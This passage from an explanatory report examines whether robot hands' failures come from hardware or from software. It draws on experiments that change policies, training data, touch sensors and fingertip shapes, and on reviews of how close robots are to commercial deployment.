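A parts list is most useful for identifying tasks that a robot's body cannot do. For example, no policy could make BiDexHand pinch and lift a two-kilogram pan. If every part meets the task's requirements and the robot still fails, researchers cannot find the cause from the list. They then have to change either the software or the body and run the task again.

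## Experiments that change the software on the same robot

Running new software on an unchanged robot is the most direct test of whether software was the limit. If a robot succeeds 20% of the time with one policy and 90% with another, its body was good enough for 90%, so the body can't explain most of the earlier failures. Unlike teleoperation, this test doesn't depend on a person coping with delay and awkward controls.

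How much a gain from new software tells us about the robot's body depends on the success rate the robot reaches. In the invented example of a robot that caps vials, the success rate was b × s, so it could never exceed b, the fraction of movements that the hand could carry out. If a new policy succeeds 99% of the time, b must be at least 0.99, and a perfect body would add almost nothing. If it succeeds 60% of the time, b could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. When a new policy brings no gain, the body may be at its limit, or the new policy may be no better than the old one.

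The result also applies only to the task and speed tested. A gripper that folds boxes reliably might still be unable to regrip a seed as fast as a mouse does.

### From one block to many tasks

In 2018, OpenAI used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy for the long-established Shadow Dexterous Hand. The policy then controlled a real hand as it turned a block to the position the researchers asked for. The simulator varied friction, weight and other properties at random, so the policy could not rely on one version of the physics. In 2019, OpenAI used a similar method to have the hand turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. An ordinary program chose which face to turn, so these figures measure handling rather than puzzle-solving.

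Each of these policies could do only one task. Most developers have since switched to large networks that learn from recordings of many tasks, so newer experiments often measure how much training on other tasks helps with a new one.

### Toyota's blind trials

The most careful comparison of this kind is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. It covers 1,800 trials on real robots and about 47,000 in simulation. The researchers pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of recordings, which covered over 500 of their own tasks and included some public robot data. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a single task and compared it, on the same robot, with a network of the same design trained from scratch on that task alone.

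The people running the real trials did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They tested the policies in random order from the same starting scene, which they recreated by laying a reference picture over the live camera image. Each policy made 50 attempts at a real-world task and usually 200 at a simulated one. A second group rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

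Pretraining helped overall, though not on every task, and it seems to have helped most when the robot faced unfamiliar conditions. Among tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy did significantly better than the one trained from scratch on two of three real tasks and three of 16 simulated ones. When test conditions differed from those in the demonstrations, it did significantly better on 10 of the 16 simulated tasks.

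The team also tested five long real-world tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as slicing an apple, installing a brake rotor on a bicycle and setting a breakfast table. The pretrained policy succeeded significantly more often than the policy trained from scratch on two of the tasks and completed more of the steps on four. The policy trained from scratch never finished setting the table, and a pretrained policy given only 15% of the table-setting demonstrations got further than it did with all of them.

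In simulation, the fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of attempts, much less often than the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network did no better overall than the single-task policies and did worse in some of the real-world tests. After the trials, the team found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered those scores.

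With fifty attempts and success near 50%, two policies have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so smaller gains on some of the inconclusive tasks may have gone undetected. The Toyota researchers also tested only one trained copy of each policy, and a second training run might have turned out differently. They deliberately made the tasks hard enough for policies to fail about half the time, so the absolute success rates are a poor guide to what the robot's body can do.

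### The Robot Olympics

Toyota's researchers chose their own tasks, while Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges without knowing which robots would attempt them. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, robots from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American.

Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52% doesn't count partial successes. The company also reports a score for progress through each task, on which its model averaged 72% and the comparison model, which had no earlier training on robot data, averaged 9%. Knowledge from images and text was evidently not enough, even with hours of demonstrations of the task itself.

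The robots' bodies made some tasks harder but not impossible. The shape of the gripper made it difficult to turn a sock inside out, but a policy learned to do it from about eight hours of data. To use a key, the robot had to reorient it with its two grippers without putting it down. A hand with more fingers might have done this more easily.

The policies were often inconsistent, and the company could have done more to make them reliable. By April 2026, it had a general model that could do several of these tasks without separate fine-tuning. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that this model closely matched specialised policies at going through a door, preparing a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

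### Practice beyond the demonstrations

A policy that only copies people tends to move at their pace, which is slow when they work by teleoperation. Reinforcement learning can make the robot faster because it rewards finishing sooner, whether or not the movement resembles a demonstration.

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a method in which the robot attempts a task and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, people also take over to correct mistakes. A second network, separate from the policy that controls the robot, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. A movement is labeled good in the training data if it brings success closer than expected. The policy learns from both good and bad labeled movements, and the developers then instruct it to produce good ones.

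The robot had two arms with two-fingered grippers throughout. The practised policy made more than twice as many espressos per hour as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and folded more than twice as many shirts per hour in the hardest laundry test. It failed about half as often on these tasks. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts at making espresso, folding T-shirts and shorts, and assembling boxes.

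The robot practiced the box task in two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which people could step in. Its output fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original level after the second. In most of the remaining failures, the robot ran out of time, which could be due to slow decisions, slow arms or both.

*RL Token* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, focuses on the few seconds in which a task is most likely to fail. The robot had to drive a small screw, thread a zip tie, and plug in an Ethernet cable and a charger. A large pretrained model controlled the easier parts. In the hardest part, it proposed a short sequence of movements and a much smaller network adjusted them. The small network received a compressed summary of what the large model had extracted from the camera images, so it didn't have to learn to interpret the images from scratch. Training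 the small network took only 15 minutes to five hours of robot data for each task.

The original policy was already fairly reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, and practice made the hardest part of these tasks about three times as fast. In the other two tasks, practice raised the start-to-finish success rate by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie.

The Ethernet cable task gives the best evidence that practice can take a robot beyond its demonstrations. After practice, half of the robot's insertions were faster than every demonstration by the expert operators. The original policy often approached the port, backed away and tried again, but the practiced robot usually inserted the plug in one smooth movement. If it missed, it used a movement that appeared in none of the demonstrations, in which it kept pressing and wiggled the plug, using the slight give in the parts to guide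 it in.

These insertions confirm that an operator's score is only a lower bound on what a robot's body can do, since the arm could work faster than skilled people had made it work. The arm's compliance helped, but the arm was just as compliant under the earlier policy, which did not make use of that compliance.

The researchers also retrained the original policy to imitate the corrections people had made during practice. This version succeeded about as often as the one trained by reinforcement learning but gained much less speed, so the extra speed probably came from the robot's own trial and error rather than from additional human examples.

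Both methods still need a person to judge success and reset the scene. During training with *RL Token*, a person also chooses when the small network takes over. The gains apply to the tasks that the robot practised.

### How much the amount and variety of data matter

Generalist AI compared three versions of its software on the same tasks. It pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 on recordings of people at work, but not the third version.

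| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

If the robot's body can support 99% success, the version without pretraining failed almost entirely because of its software. A different gripper might have made the tasks easier to learn, but the robot didn't need one to succeed. GEN-1 also folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0, and could work faster than its demonstrations.

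The table doesn't show which software change mattered most. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, and also used reinforcement learning and a new way of running the network. The company says other tasks it attempted did not reach 99%.

Ai and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its quality. They ranked recordings of people folding laundry by speed and neatness, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% or 80%, or on all of them. Models trained with labels for speed, quality and mistakes improved with each addition, even though the added recordings were worse. Without the labels, adding recordings sometimes made the models worse, probably because they could not distinguish good examples from bad ones.

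A second experiment tested whether the variety of the training data matters. The researchers trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks that the developers had not deliberately taught it. The variety of a dataset can therefore matter more than its size, which supports the doubt raised earlier about collecting data from industrial robots that repeat one motion.

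The Toyota team also compared pretraining datasets of different sizes. It pretrained versions of its network on a quarter, half, and all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus public data. It then fine-tuned each version on five new tasks in simulation. With only 15% of the available demonstrations for each new task, every increase in pretraining data brought a significant improvement. The amount of pretraining mattered less when demonstrations were plentiful.

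More data can also hurt performance if the mix is wrong. Pei cites the DexWild project, in which a policy did worse when the ratio of human to robot recordings was too high.

Good pretraining can greatly reduce the data a new task requires. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 83% after training on five minutes of data per task. The model succeeded 59% of the time with only one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no retraining. These tasks were short and simple.

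Unfamiliar tasks are still harder than familiar ones. NVIDIA reports that its GR00T-N1.5 model succeeded in 38.3% of attempts at 12 new kinds of movement, compared with 13.1% for the previous version, which mostly repeated tasks it already knew. The newer *π0.7* model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues say their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are truly new.

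Their model folded shirts almost as well as human operators did with the same pair of large industrial arms. Ten experienced operators who had never used those arms for folding succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model, which had no folding data from the arms, succeeded 80% of the time. The operators were on their first attempts and might have done better with practice. But better software had nearly closed the gap that Hausman's test measures, at least for this task.

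The same model could also learn from spoken coaching. It had not been trained on any recordings of a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but it could do the task when a person told it each step. The developers then trained a second policy to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. The robot could already make the necessary movements and had lacked only a way to choose their order.

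### Weak transfer between related tasks

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer with many-jointed hands. The study used simulated Shadow hands, the kind OpenAI had used, on 30 tasks divided into six groups by the action they require, such as pressing a button or turning a knob. In each group, a policy received 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks but only eight of the fifth. If the policy had learned the shared action, training on the first four tasks should have improved its performance on the fifth.

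The best of six policies, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of attempts across all 30 tasks. No policy averaged above 15% on the new tasks. Data from the related tasks raised π0.5's average on the new tasks by only 4.2 percentage points, from about 8% to 12%.

The body cannot be the main reason for these failures, because people had recorded at least eight successful demonstrations of every task through the same simulated hands. The recordings don't show how often the operators failed first, but the successes are enough to show that the hands can do every task.

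Data from other tasks helped or hurt depending on which tasks it came from and when the policy trained on it. π0.5 turned a dishwasher knob 36% of the time after training on the eight demonstrations alone. Adding data from other turning tasks raised this to 46%, while adding data from tasks such as taking a cup out of a cabinet lowered it to 32%. Timing mattered more than the choice of tasks. When the policy finished training on the other turning tasks before starting on the dishwasher knob, it succeeded only 8% of the time, apparently because the second round of training disrupted what it had learned in the first.

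On five of the six new tasks, training on the related data plus eight demonstrations of the new task worked about as well as training on 16 to 32 demonstrations of the new task alone. This is a useful reduction, but a person who can turn one knob would not need eight demonstrations to turn another.

The researchers deliberately made the benchmark difficult by changing the camera, lighting, physics or object positions in 80% of attempts. The policies also had little training data from these hands, whereas Physical Intelligence develops its models mainly with two-fingered grippers. The low scores are therefore compatible with the good results of *π0.7*. They suggest that a more capable hand may at first widen the software gap, because experience with grippers doesn't teach a policy how to coordinate many fingers.

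### Where better software stopped helping

Few of these studies attribute the remaining failures to the robot's body. The clearest exception is the Robot Olympics, in which Physical Intelligence completed three of the five gold-medal tasks and said its robot could not physically do the other two. One was the dress shirt, whose sleeve was too narrow for the gripper, a problem the company said it should fix in its next hardware revision. The other was peeling an orange, which the robot managed when the developers broke the rules by giving it a metal tool. The software was therefore good enough to peel the orange after a small change to the hardware.

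The robot's body was the obstacle in every gold-medal task on that list that the company could not demonstrate. Software still limited how reliably the robots did the other tasks. A better gripper may therefore be needed to complete as many tasks as possible once, but doing the same chore every day may require a better policy.

In other cases, it is less clear whether hardware or software is the limit. With the screwdriver, much of the useful view came from the camera on the opposite arm, so another camera might have helped as much as more practice. Ai and colleagues found the large industrial arms harder to operate and less suitable for very precise grasps than their usual robots, but they did not measure how much of the remaining failure the arms caused. Pei concludes more generally that a policy trained for many robots is still subject to each robot's limits on force, delay and contact.

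These researchers mostly work on software, so they had more reason to try another policy than another hand. A failure they attribute to poor learning might disappear with a better fingertip. Their explanation is plausible but unproven without testing different hardware.

### Chosen tasks and companies' own trials

Developers usually choose tasks that suit their robots. A two-fingered gripper can fold boxes and pack phones, but it may not be able to use a ratchet. If researchers test only tasks that the robot's body can already do, every failure will look like a software problem. The average gain from better software on these tasks then overstates how much software would help with manipulation in general. Holson's list is less vulnerable to this bias, but it contains only 15 tasks.

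A weak comparison policy, unlike task selection, can explain why one policy beats another on the same task. *RL Token*, for example, did far better than HIL-SERL, an older method that never learned to insert the Ethernet cable. HIL-SERL normally sends the robot 10 commands a second and explores only a small area, but in this test it had to send 50 a second without that restriction. *RL Token*'s advantage might have been smaller under the conditions HIL-SERL was designed for.

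Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI also count their own robots' successes. Toyota did too, although its blind trials made favouritism harder. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling new situations seems to need about ten times as much data. A high score in the developer's own laboratory may therefore fall sharply elsewhere. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot can appear to have mastered a task in a demonstration but prove unreliable in use.

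Independent tests would help, but someone has to pay for the robots and reset the scene after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes another problem with RoboArena, a public ranking in which volunteers compare pairs of policies. Some volunteer teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which, according to the post, is a sign that developers have begun to game the rankings.

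## Experiments that change the hand or the sensors

Researchers can also keep the learning method and change the robot's hand or sensors. They usually have to retrain the policy for each version of the robot, because a policy trained on other hands does badly on a new one. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) tested one grasping policy on four hands absent from its training, each on four arms, and the policy succeeded in 17.45% of attempts on average. With one of these hands, it succeeded more than 26% of the time on two of the arms and less than 7% on the other two. Scores like these mostly reflect how well the policy transfers to an unfamiliar combination of arm and hand, so they are a poor way to rank hands.

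### Adding touch to the same hand

*MILE* (Du, Ren et al., 2025) tested the effect of touch sensing on a four-fingered hand with 17 degrees of freedom. In each fingertip, a small camera behind a soft gel pad films how the gel deforms on contact. An operator wearing a matching exoskeleton recorded the demonstrations, including about 200 of unscrewing a bottle cap. The researchers trained two imitation-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, once with only camera images and joint positions and once with the fingertip images added. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts at each task.

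| Task | Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy with touch | ACT | ACT with touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a cap | 9 | 11 | 23 | 27 |
| Rotating a ball | 7 | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Rotating a toy | 5 | 6 | 13 | 17 |
| Pinching an egg | 6 | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| Rotating a cube | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| All tasks | 21% | 27% | 45% | 67% |

Du and colleagues report that touch raised success by 25% on average. Their results table shows gains of 23 percentage points for ACT and 6 for Diffusion Policy. Half of ACT's extra successes came from the egg, which the policies without touch often crushed or dropped. Most of the other gains are small enough that each could be luck, but success was higher with touch in all ten comparisons. If touch made no difference, that would happen only about once in a thousand experiments.

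The experiment varied both the sensors and the learning method, so it can also show which limited success more. With Diffusion Policy and no touch sensing, the robot succeeded 21% of the time. Adding touch raised this to 27%, while switching to ACT instead raised it to 45%, so software was the bigger limit at first. But touch helped almost four times as much with ACT as with Diffusion Policy. A better hand likewise helped the invented vial-capping robot more once its policy was good.

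This test changed only the policy's inputs, so it measures how much the information from the fingertips helped, but not how much the soft gel itself helped.

*RAPID Hand* (Wan, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect of touch, using a five-fingered hand with 96 pressure sensors on each fingertip and a camera at the wrist. With all its inputs, the policy succeeded in all 50 attempts at rolling an object within the hand and all 50 at shifting one across the hand. Without touch, it succeeded 6 and 9 times, respectively. In a third task, retrieving an object without grasping it, touch made almost no difference (24 successes with it and 22 without).

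What the drop from 50 to 6 means depends on how the policy was trained. A policy that learned with touch and then lost it would be like the people whose fingertips Johansson numbed. One trained without touch from the start might have learned to rely on the camera, as ACT did when it unscrewed 23 of 30 caps by sight. Removing the joint positions cut the same two scores to 4 and 5, so the policy apparently depended on every input it had. The drop may therefore overstate how much a robot needs touch for these tasks.

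### Changing the shape of the hand

A small change in the hand's shape can matter more than any of these sensors. In *From Power to Precision*, Ye, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapted a multi-fingered hand to pick up small, thin objects. They first simplified the control, so that the thumb and index finger closed in parallel while the other fingers stayed still. They then 3D-printed covers that gave the two fingertips flat surfaces to press together. The table shows how often each version grasped small objects that were not in its training data.

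| Version | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original fingertips and control | 12.5% | 53.9% |
| Original fingertips, new control | 20% | 59.0% |
| New fingertips, new control | 82.5% | 64.2% |

Adding two plastic covers raised the success rate on the real robot from 20% to 82.5%. These percentages are consistent with 40 attempts per version, and if so, the increase is far too large to be luck. The hand could still grip larger objects with the covers on, succeeding in 80% of real attempts.

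The simulator greatly underestimated the benefit of the new fingertips, perhaps because its contact model let poor fingertips work better than they do in reality. Comparisons of hands in simulation may therefore understate the importance of hardware. Ye and colleagues did not report results for the new fingertips with the old control, so some of the gain may depend on combining the new fingertips with the new control.

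Whole hands are harder to compare fairly. *PACT* (2026) tested a new hand against the LEAP Hand, an inexpensive research model, and against a hand that touched objects only with its fingertips. Each hand made five attempts to lift each of ten everyday objects and hold it for three seconds. The new hand did better than the LEAP Hand on seven objects and worse on one, while the fingertip-only hand succeeded in 32% of attempts. But some of the LEAP Hand's failures occurred because the program that calculated its joint angles sometimes jumped between two solutions, which made the fingers twitch. Better software might have narrowed the gap without any change to the hand.

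The result can also depend on how long the policies train. *ISyHand* (2025) used the same reinforcement learning method to train several simulated hands to turn a cube repeatedly. A new hand with a jointed palm learned fastest early on. After much longer training, its best policy completed a median of 70 turns in a row, compared with 71 for the LEAP Hand and 69 for the Allegro Hand, another research model. A version of the new hand with a flat palm completed 60. The jointed palm seems to have helped with this task, but the new hand's advantage over the LEAP and Allegro hands was that it learned faster.

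The choice of task also affects any comparison between a two-fingered gripper and a many-fingered hand, because picking and placing will favour the gripper and turning an object within the grasp will favour the hand. *Physical AI* notes that a gripper needs only one opening command, so its grasps are easy to record and to transfer between arms. But its contact points are fixed, so to turn an object the robot may have to let it slip, put it down and grasp it again, or push it against something. A hand can turn the object without releasing it, but the policy has to coordinate many contacts.

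*DexFormer 2.0* tested its frozen policy on grippers, where it succeeded in 7.55 to 16.62% of attempts, depending on the gripper. But the policy acted as if it were controlling a LEAP Hand, and a fixed rule converted the distance between the imaginary hand's thumb and index finger into the opening of the jaws. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a gripper could do with a policy trained for it.

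### How a soft hand can replace computation

A stiff finger has to stop in almost exactly the right place. For small errors, the extra force on an object is roughly

extra force = stiffness of the finger × error in its position

Suppose a finger closes one millimetre too far. If its stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, it presses 10 newtons too hard, which could crush or eject a light object. If its stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, the extra force is only 0.2 newtons. A robot with stiff fingers therefore needs to measure the object accurately or sense the force and react quickly. Soft fingers make much of that work unnecessary.

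Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022), in *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, used the *RBO Hand 3* (2022), which has silicone fingers and 16 air-driven actuators. They watched themselves turn a cube in their own hands, then imitated the movement by adjusting the robot's air levels with the sliders of a music mixing board. They saved 13 of these settings and had a computer play them back in order. The hand had no sensors, and the researchers used no model of the object and no machine learning.

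The sequence works by narrowing down where the cube can be. First, the little finger rises and pushes the cube towards the middle and ring fingers, so its exact starting position along that line no longer matters. The thumb and ring finger then clamp it from opposite sides, which removes most of the uncertainty in the other direction. Next, the ring finger curls while the thumb straightens, which spins the cube by about 90 degrees. The spin is fast and imprecise, but the two digits also keep the cube from sliding sideways. The thumb then presses the cube against the curved ring finger, which lines it up. Finally, the fingers pass the cube back by one finger's width, roughly to where it began, and the sequence can start again.

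At each step, the fingers push the cube into a known position, so a sensor doesn't have to find it. Bhatt and colleagues tracked 33 successful runs in which the starting position varied by up to 4.5 centimetres, the width of the cube, and the starting angle by 23 degrees. The cube's paths converged as the hand moved. The same commands worked on seven objects, including a cylinder and cubes of different sizes, and with turns taking from 0.8 seconds to more than a minute. In one run, the hand turned a Rubik's cube 140 times before dropping it.

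This simple program fails when its assumptions are wrong. It could not turn pyramids or spheres. Objects that were too large blocked the fingers, and heavy ones bent them out of shape. The hand also couldn't detect that it had dropped the cube, and a person had chosen its movements in advance.

Bhatt and colleagues showed that a soft hand can work without sensing, but they did not test the same movements on a stiff hand, so their experiment does not show how much softness contributed. The choice of movements also contributed, since engineers have long used similar pushes to line up parts without sensors. *Dexterous Soft Hands Linearize Feedback-Control for In-Hand Manipulation* (2023) later added strain and bend sensors to the same hand to measure how its fingers deformed, and the hand learned a turning skill within minutes. Feedback was still useful with a soft hand, and softness may have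 made feedback control easier to learn.

Animals may also use soft paws to tolerate small errors. This would help a mouse with its very fast regrips, but the mouse studies described earlier did not measure how much the paw's softness contributes.

### ARIA's case for developing bodies and controllers together

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, built a robotics programme around this kind of result. *Robotic Dexterity* (Read, 2024) contrasts two ways of making robots, which Read calls the Genesis and Darwin paradigms. In the Genesis paradigm, engineers build a body, and then programmers or human operators bring it to life, as God does with Adam. In the Darwin paradigm, body and controller develop together for a particular purpose, as in evolution, and the body's mechanics take over part of the control. Read doesn't want engineers to copy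 animals, and the programme's suggestions include gecko-like adhesion and cameras in the fingertips.

Read also objects to the argument from teleoperation, because human brains are very good at working around bad hardware. A program might need an enormous amount of computing to do the same.

This is a good objection to one version of the argument. An operator's success shows that suitable software could control the body, but not that such software would be easy to create. A better hand might be the quicker route to the same result, just as the printed fingertips helped Ye's robot more than the new control did. The objection doesn't show that useful work is impossible with today's bodies. Read's worry about the cost of computing is weaker, because robots can already carry computers with more processing power than a squirrel's brain is estimated to have. Demonstrations are scarcer than chips,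 so a hand that tolerates errors could be most valuable if it reduces the number of demonstrations the robot needs.

Read cites insects as evidence that bodies can do part of the work, since they fly, forage and handle objects with only about a million neurons. The source given is an online video about bees from *Science* magazine. A million neurons would perform about 0.01 trillion FLOP/s at the middle conversion of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and 1 trillion at the highest conversion. A Jetson T5000 can perform about 500 times the higher figure. If insect brains are a fair guide, robots have more than enough computing power for some kinds of handling.

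That supports the claim that animals can handle objects with little computation, but it doesn't show that their bodies are the reason. Insects may also have very efficient software, which evolution had a long time to refine. A small nervous system isn't necessarily simple, as the worm *C. elegans* illustrates. Insects also do a narrower range of tasks than a squirrel, and their size helps them. Weight shrinks faster than surface area as an object gets smaller, so a tiny seed is easier to hold by friction or adhesion, and dropping it does less harm.

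Read's thesis about the benefit of putting control into the body would be easier to test on robots than on insects. Researchers could train networks of several sizes on the same task with a stiff hand and a soft one, and find the smallest network and dataset that reach, say, 90% success with each. If the soft hand needed much less of both across many tasks, Read would be right. Bhatt's cube is a striking example, but it is a single case, and people designed the skill manually for one kind of movement.

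### Scoring hardware and software separately

To separate the contributions of hardware and software, a laboratory has to keep the task fixed and change one part at a time. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) presents three boards designed for such tests. One has the tightly spaced cable sockets of a data centre, one has car wiring, and one has gearbox parts. Each board costs a few hundred dollars at most, and the designs are public, so other laboratories can try different robots on the same task.

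The published results cover only the data-centre board. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper had to unplug a fibre-optic connector, wipe it on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The researchers kept the arm, the gripper and the general design of the policy the same, and trained on about 100 demonstrations of each phase. They tested six combinations of cameras and image data, with 48 trials of each. The robot always cleaned the connector successfully once it had grasped it, so they left that phase out of the score:

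total score = (successful grasps + successful insertions) ÷ 96

The robot's lowest total score was 36%, using only the colour image from a single wrist camera. Its highest was 76%, after a second colour camera was added to view the whole scene. These scores overstate the robot's reliability because a trial that ends after a good grasp still gets half the credit. Based on the published percentages, the robot completed the whole task in about 12 of 48 trials with one camera and in 26 to 31 with two.

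A second camera can therefore more than double the number of completed tasks with no change to the gripper. But part of the gap was due to software. The wrist camera also measures depth, and a policy that used only its depth data scored 52%, up from 36%, with no new hardware. Wrist force readings helped during insertion but made no measurable difference in the other phases.

These scores don't reflect the gripper's limits. The gripper was too clumsy to work between neighbouring cables, so He and colleagues left every other socket empty. Measuring its effect would require filling the sockets and repeating the trials with a slimmer gripper or a hand. The policies had limits too. One failed after the researchers removed a red block from the background, so they cropped the images. The team works for Analog Devices, which makes one of the depth cameras in the test. That camera beat a rival depth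 camera by 7 points, but the two colour cameras beat both.

Another approach scores each step of a task separately. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Jigsaw-based Benchmarking for Learning Robotic Manipulation*, had three robot arms assemble a small jigsaw puzzle with the same algorithms. They scored how well the software located and identified the pieces, how often the robot picked one up, and how long the arm took to move. The arms performed about equally well. All used the same suction cup, which lifted the flat pieces every time, so the test could show problems with vision or speed but not with dexterity.

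### A hand that embroiders

In September 2026, the Chinese company Agilink released a video of its OmniHand 3 Ultra doing Suzhou embroidery, a traditional craft that uses very fine silk. Kardoudi (2026) reports in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* that the embroiderer Fu Xianghong trained the hand to split silk strands, thread a needle, stretch fabric over a frame and stitch. 智东西 (2026) reports in *机器人“拜师”苏绣！最细的活，最硬的考题* that the needle's eye is at most 0.15 millimetres wide and that the video contains no computer animation.

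The hand has 21 independently driven degrees of freedom, cameras behind its fingertips to sense touch, and more touch sensors across the fingers and palm. Agilink also used reinforcement learning and recordings from teleoperation, at least for the step in which some fingers lift a thread while others hold still. The demonstration shows that this combination of hand, sensors and training can do some very delicate work, but not which part made the difference.

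It is also unclear how much the robot did alone. Splitting a thread into sixteenths takes four rounds of halving. According to 智东西, the hand did the first two or three operations itself, and the embroiderer helped with the rest. The company published no success rates, so we don't know how many attempts it took to get the needle in.

Agilink could learn much more with the equipment it already has. It could retrain the policy without touch, and if the new policy did as well, the touch sensors would not explain the result. It could also have skilled operators try to thread the needle by teleoperating the same hand. If they failed where the policy succeeded, the training would explain much of the success. A fair test of the hand itself would need an older hand with the same sensors and a policy trained as much.

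### Why a null result is ambiguous

If a new finger or sensor makes no difference, the policy may not have learned to use it, so the result doesn't prove that the robot didn't need it. In Du's experiment, Diffusion Policy gained little from the fingertip sensors, but ACT gained more with the same hand. If the researchers had tested only Diffusion Policy, they might have wrongly concluded that touch was hardly worth adding.

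Weak software is especially likely to limit many-fingered hands. Capuano, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) point out in *orca* that hands are harder to teleoperate than grippers, so most of the large datasets come from grippers. The programs for controlling and simulating hands are also scattered and often incompatible. A hand that only equals a gripper today may therefore have more room to improve.

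*orca* is an attempt to fix this with shared software for a 3D-printed hand that costs about $3,000. In a first test, a policy trained on ten demonstrations turned an object within a simulated hand in nine of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, but the result suggests that standard learning methods can work with many-fingered hands once the data are in a usable form.

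A null result can also occur because a different fault hides the benefit. If a robot fails to find an object in 80% of attempts, even perfect fingertips can help only in the remaining 20%. In Wan's retrieval task, the robot failed about half the time with or without touch, so the main problem may have been planning a long sequence of movements. Small samples, as in Toyota's trials, add to the uncertainty.

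Positive results can also mislead. A touch sensor may help a policy trained on 200 demonstrations but become unnecessary after much more training, if the policy learns to judge force by sight. Physical Intelligence's robots apparently learned to do this when spreading peanut butter. Researchers therefore have to measure a sensor's value again as the software improves.

When adding touch sensors doesn't improve a robot's performance, researchers can investigate why with little extra work by feeding scrambled touch readings to the policy that was trained with touch. If the policy succeeds as often as before, it wasn't using the sensors, and a better policy might still benefit from them. If it starts to drop things, it was using touch. Since it had done no better than a policy without touch, the cameras were probably supplying much the same information.

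## What limits robots at work

A laboratory trial may last only 50 attempts. At work, a robot may have to do the same job thousands of times a day and cost less than the person who would otherwise do it. Deployments can therefore expose problems, such as wear, that short trials miss. But their results are hard to attribute to hardware or software, because companies usually change the robot, the software and the workplace together.

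### Epoch AI's review of tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 11 manipulation tasks for Epoch AI by how close the best robot was to doing them commercially. They accepted any type of robot that worked without human control.

| Grade | What robots have done | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
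| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work on a limited scale | None |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking and placing varied items |

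Warehouse picking was the only task to reach production. In the lowest-graded tasks, people still did much of the work. The best furniture-assembly robot held one type of plank in place while a person drove the screws, and cooking robots started with ingredients that people had peeled and cut.

The grades also depend on how the task is defined. Rivière and Denain's version of package sorting includes spreading out soft packages so that a scanner can read them. Figure's humanoid did this for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at a quarter of a worker's speed, but Rivière and Denain knew of no robot doing it commercially. Ambi Robotics' specialised machines were already in commercial use, but for a different sorting job.

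Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transferring skills to new tasks and places. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place. That can be enough in a warehouse, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot, but a home changes with each new object, such as a pan. Even doors are still a problem. One researcher answered "Not reliably" when Quanta Magazine (2026) asked researchers at Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics whether their humanoids could handle any doorway or set of stairs.

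They consider speed a smaller problem. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. This argument is more convincing for homes than for factories. Twenty hours is 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift, so the longer day can make up for a robot being 2.5 times slower, but not ten times slower.

The evidence on transfer is also incomplete. Few developers have tested their policies in a new setting, such as a second kitchen, and an untested policy might work there. The review measures reliability mainly by success rates, which don't reflect how long a hand lasts, so it doesn't show whether wear is a bigger obstacle than transfer.

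### Amazon's Vulcan

Amazon's Vulcan robots put items into the fabric compartments of tall shelving units, called pods, and take them out. To make this work, Amazon changed both the gripper and the workplace.

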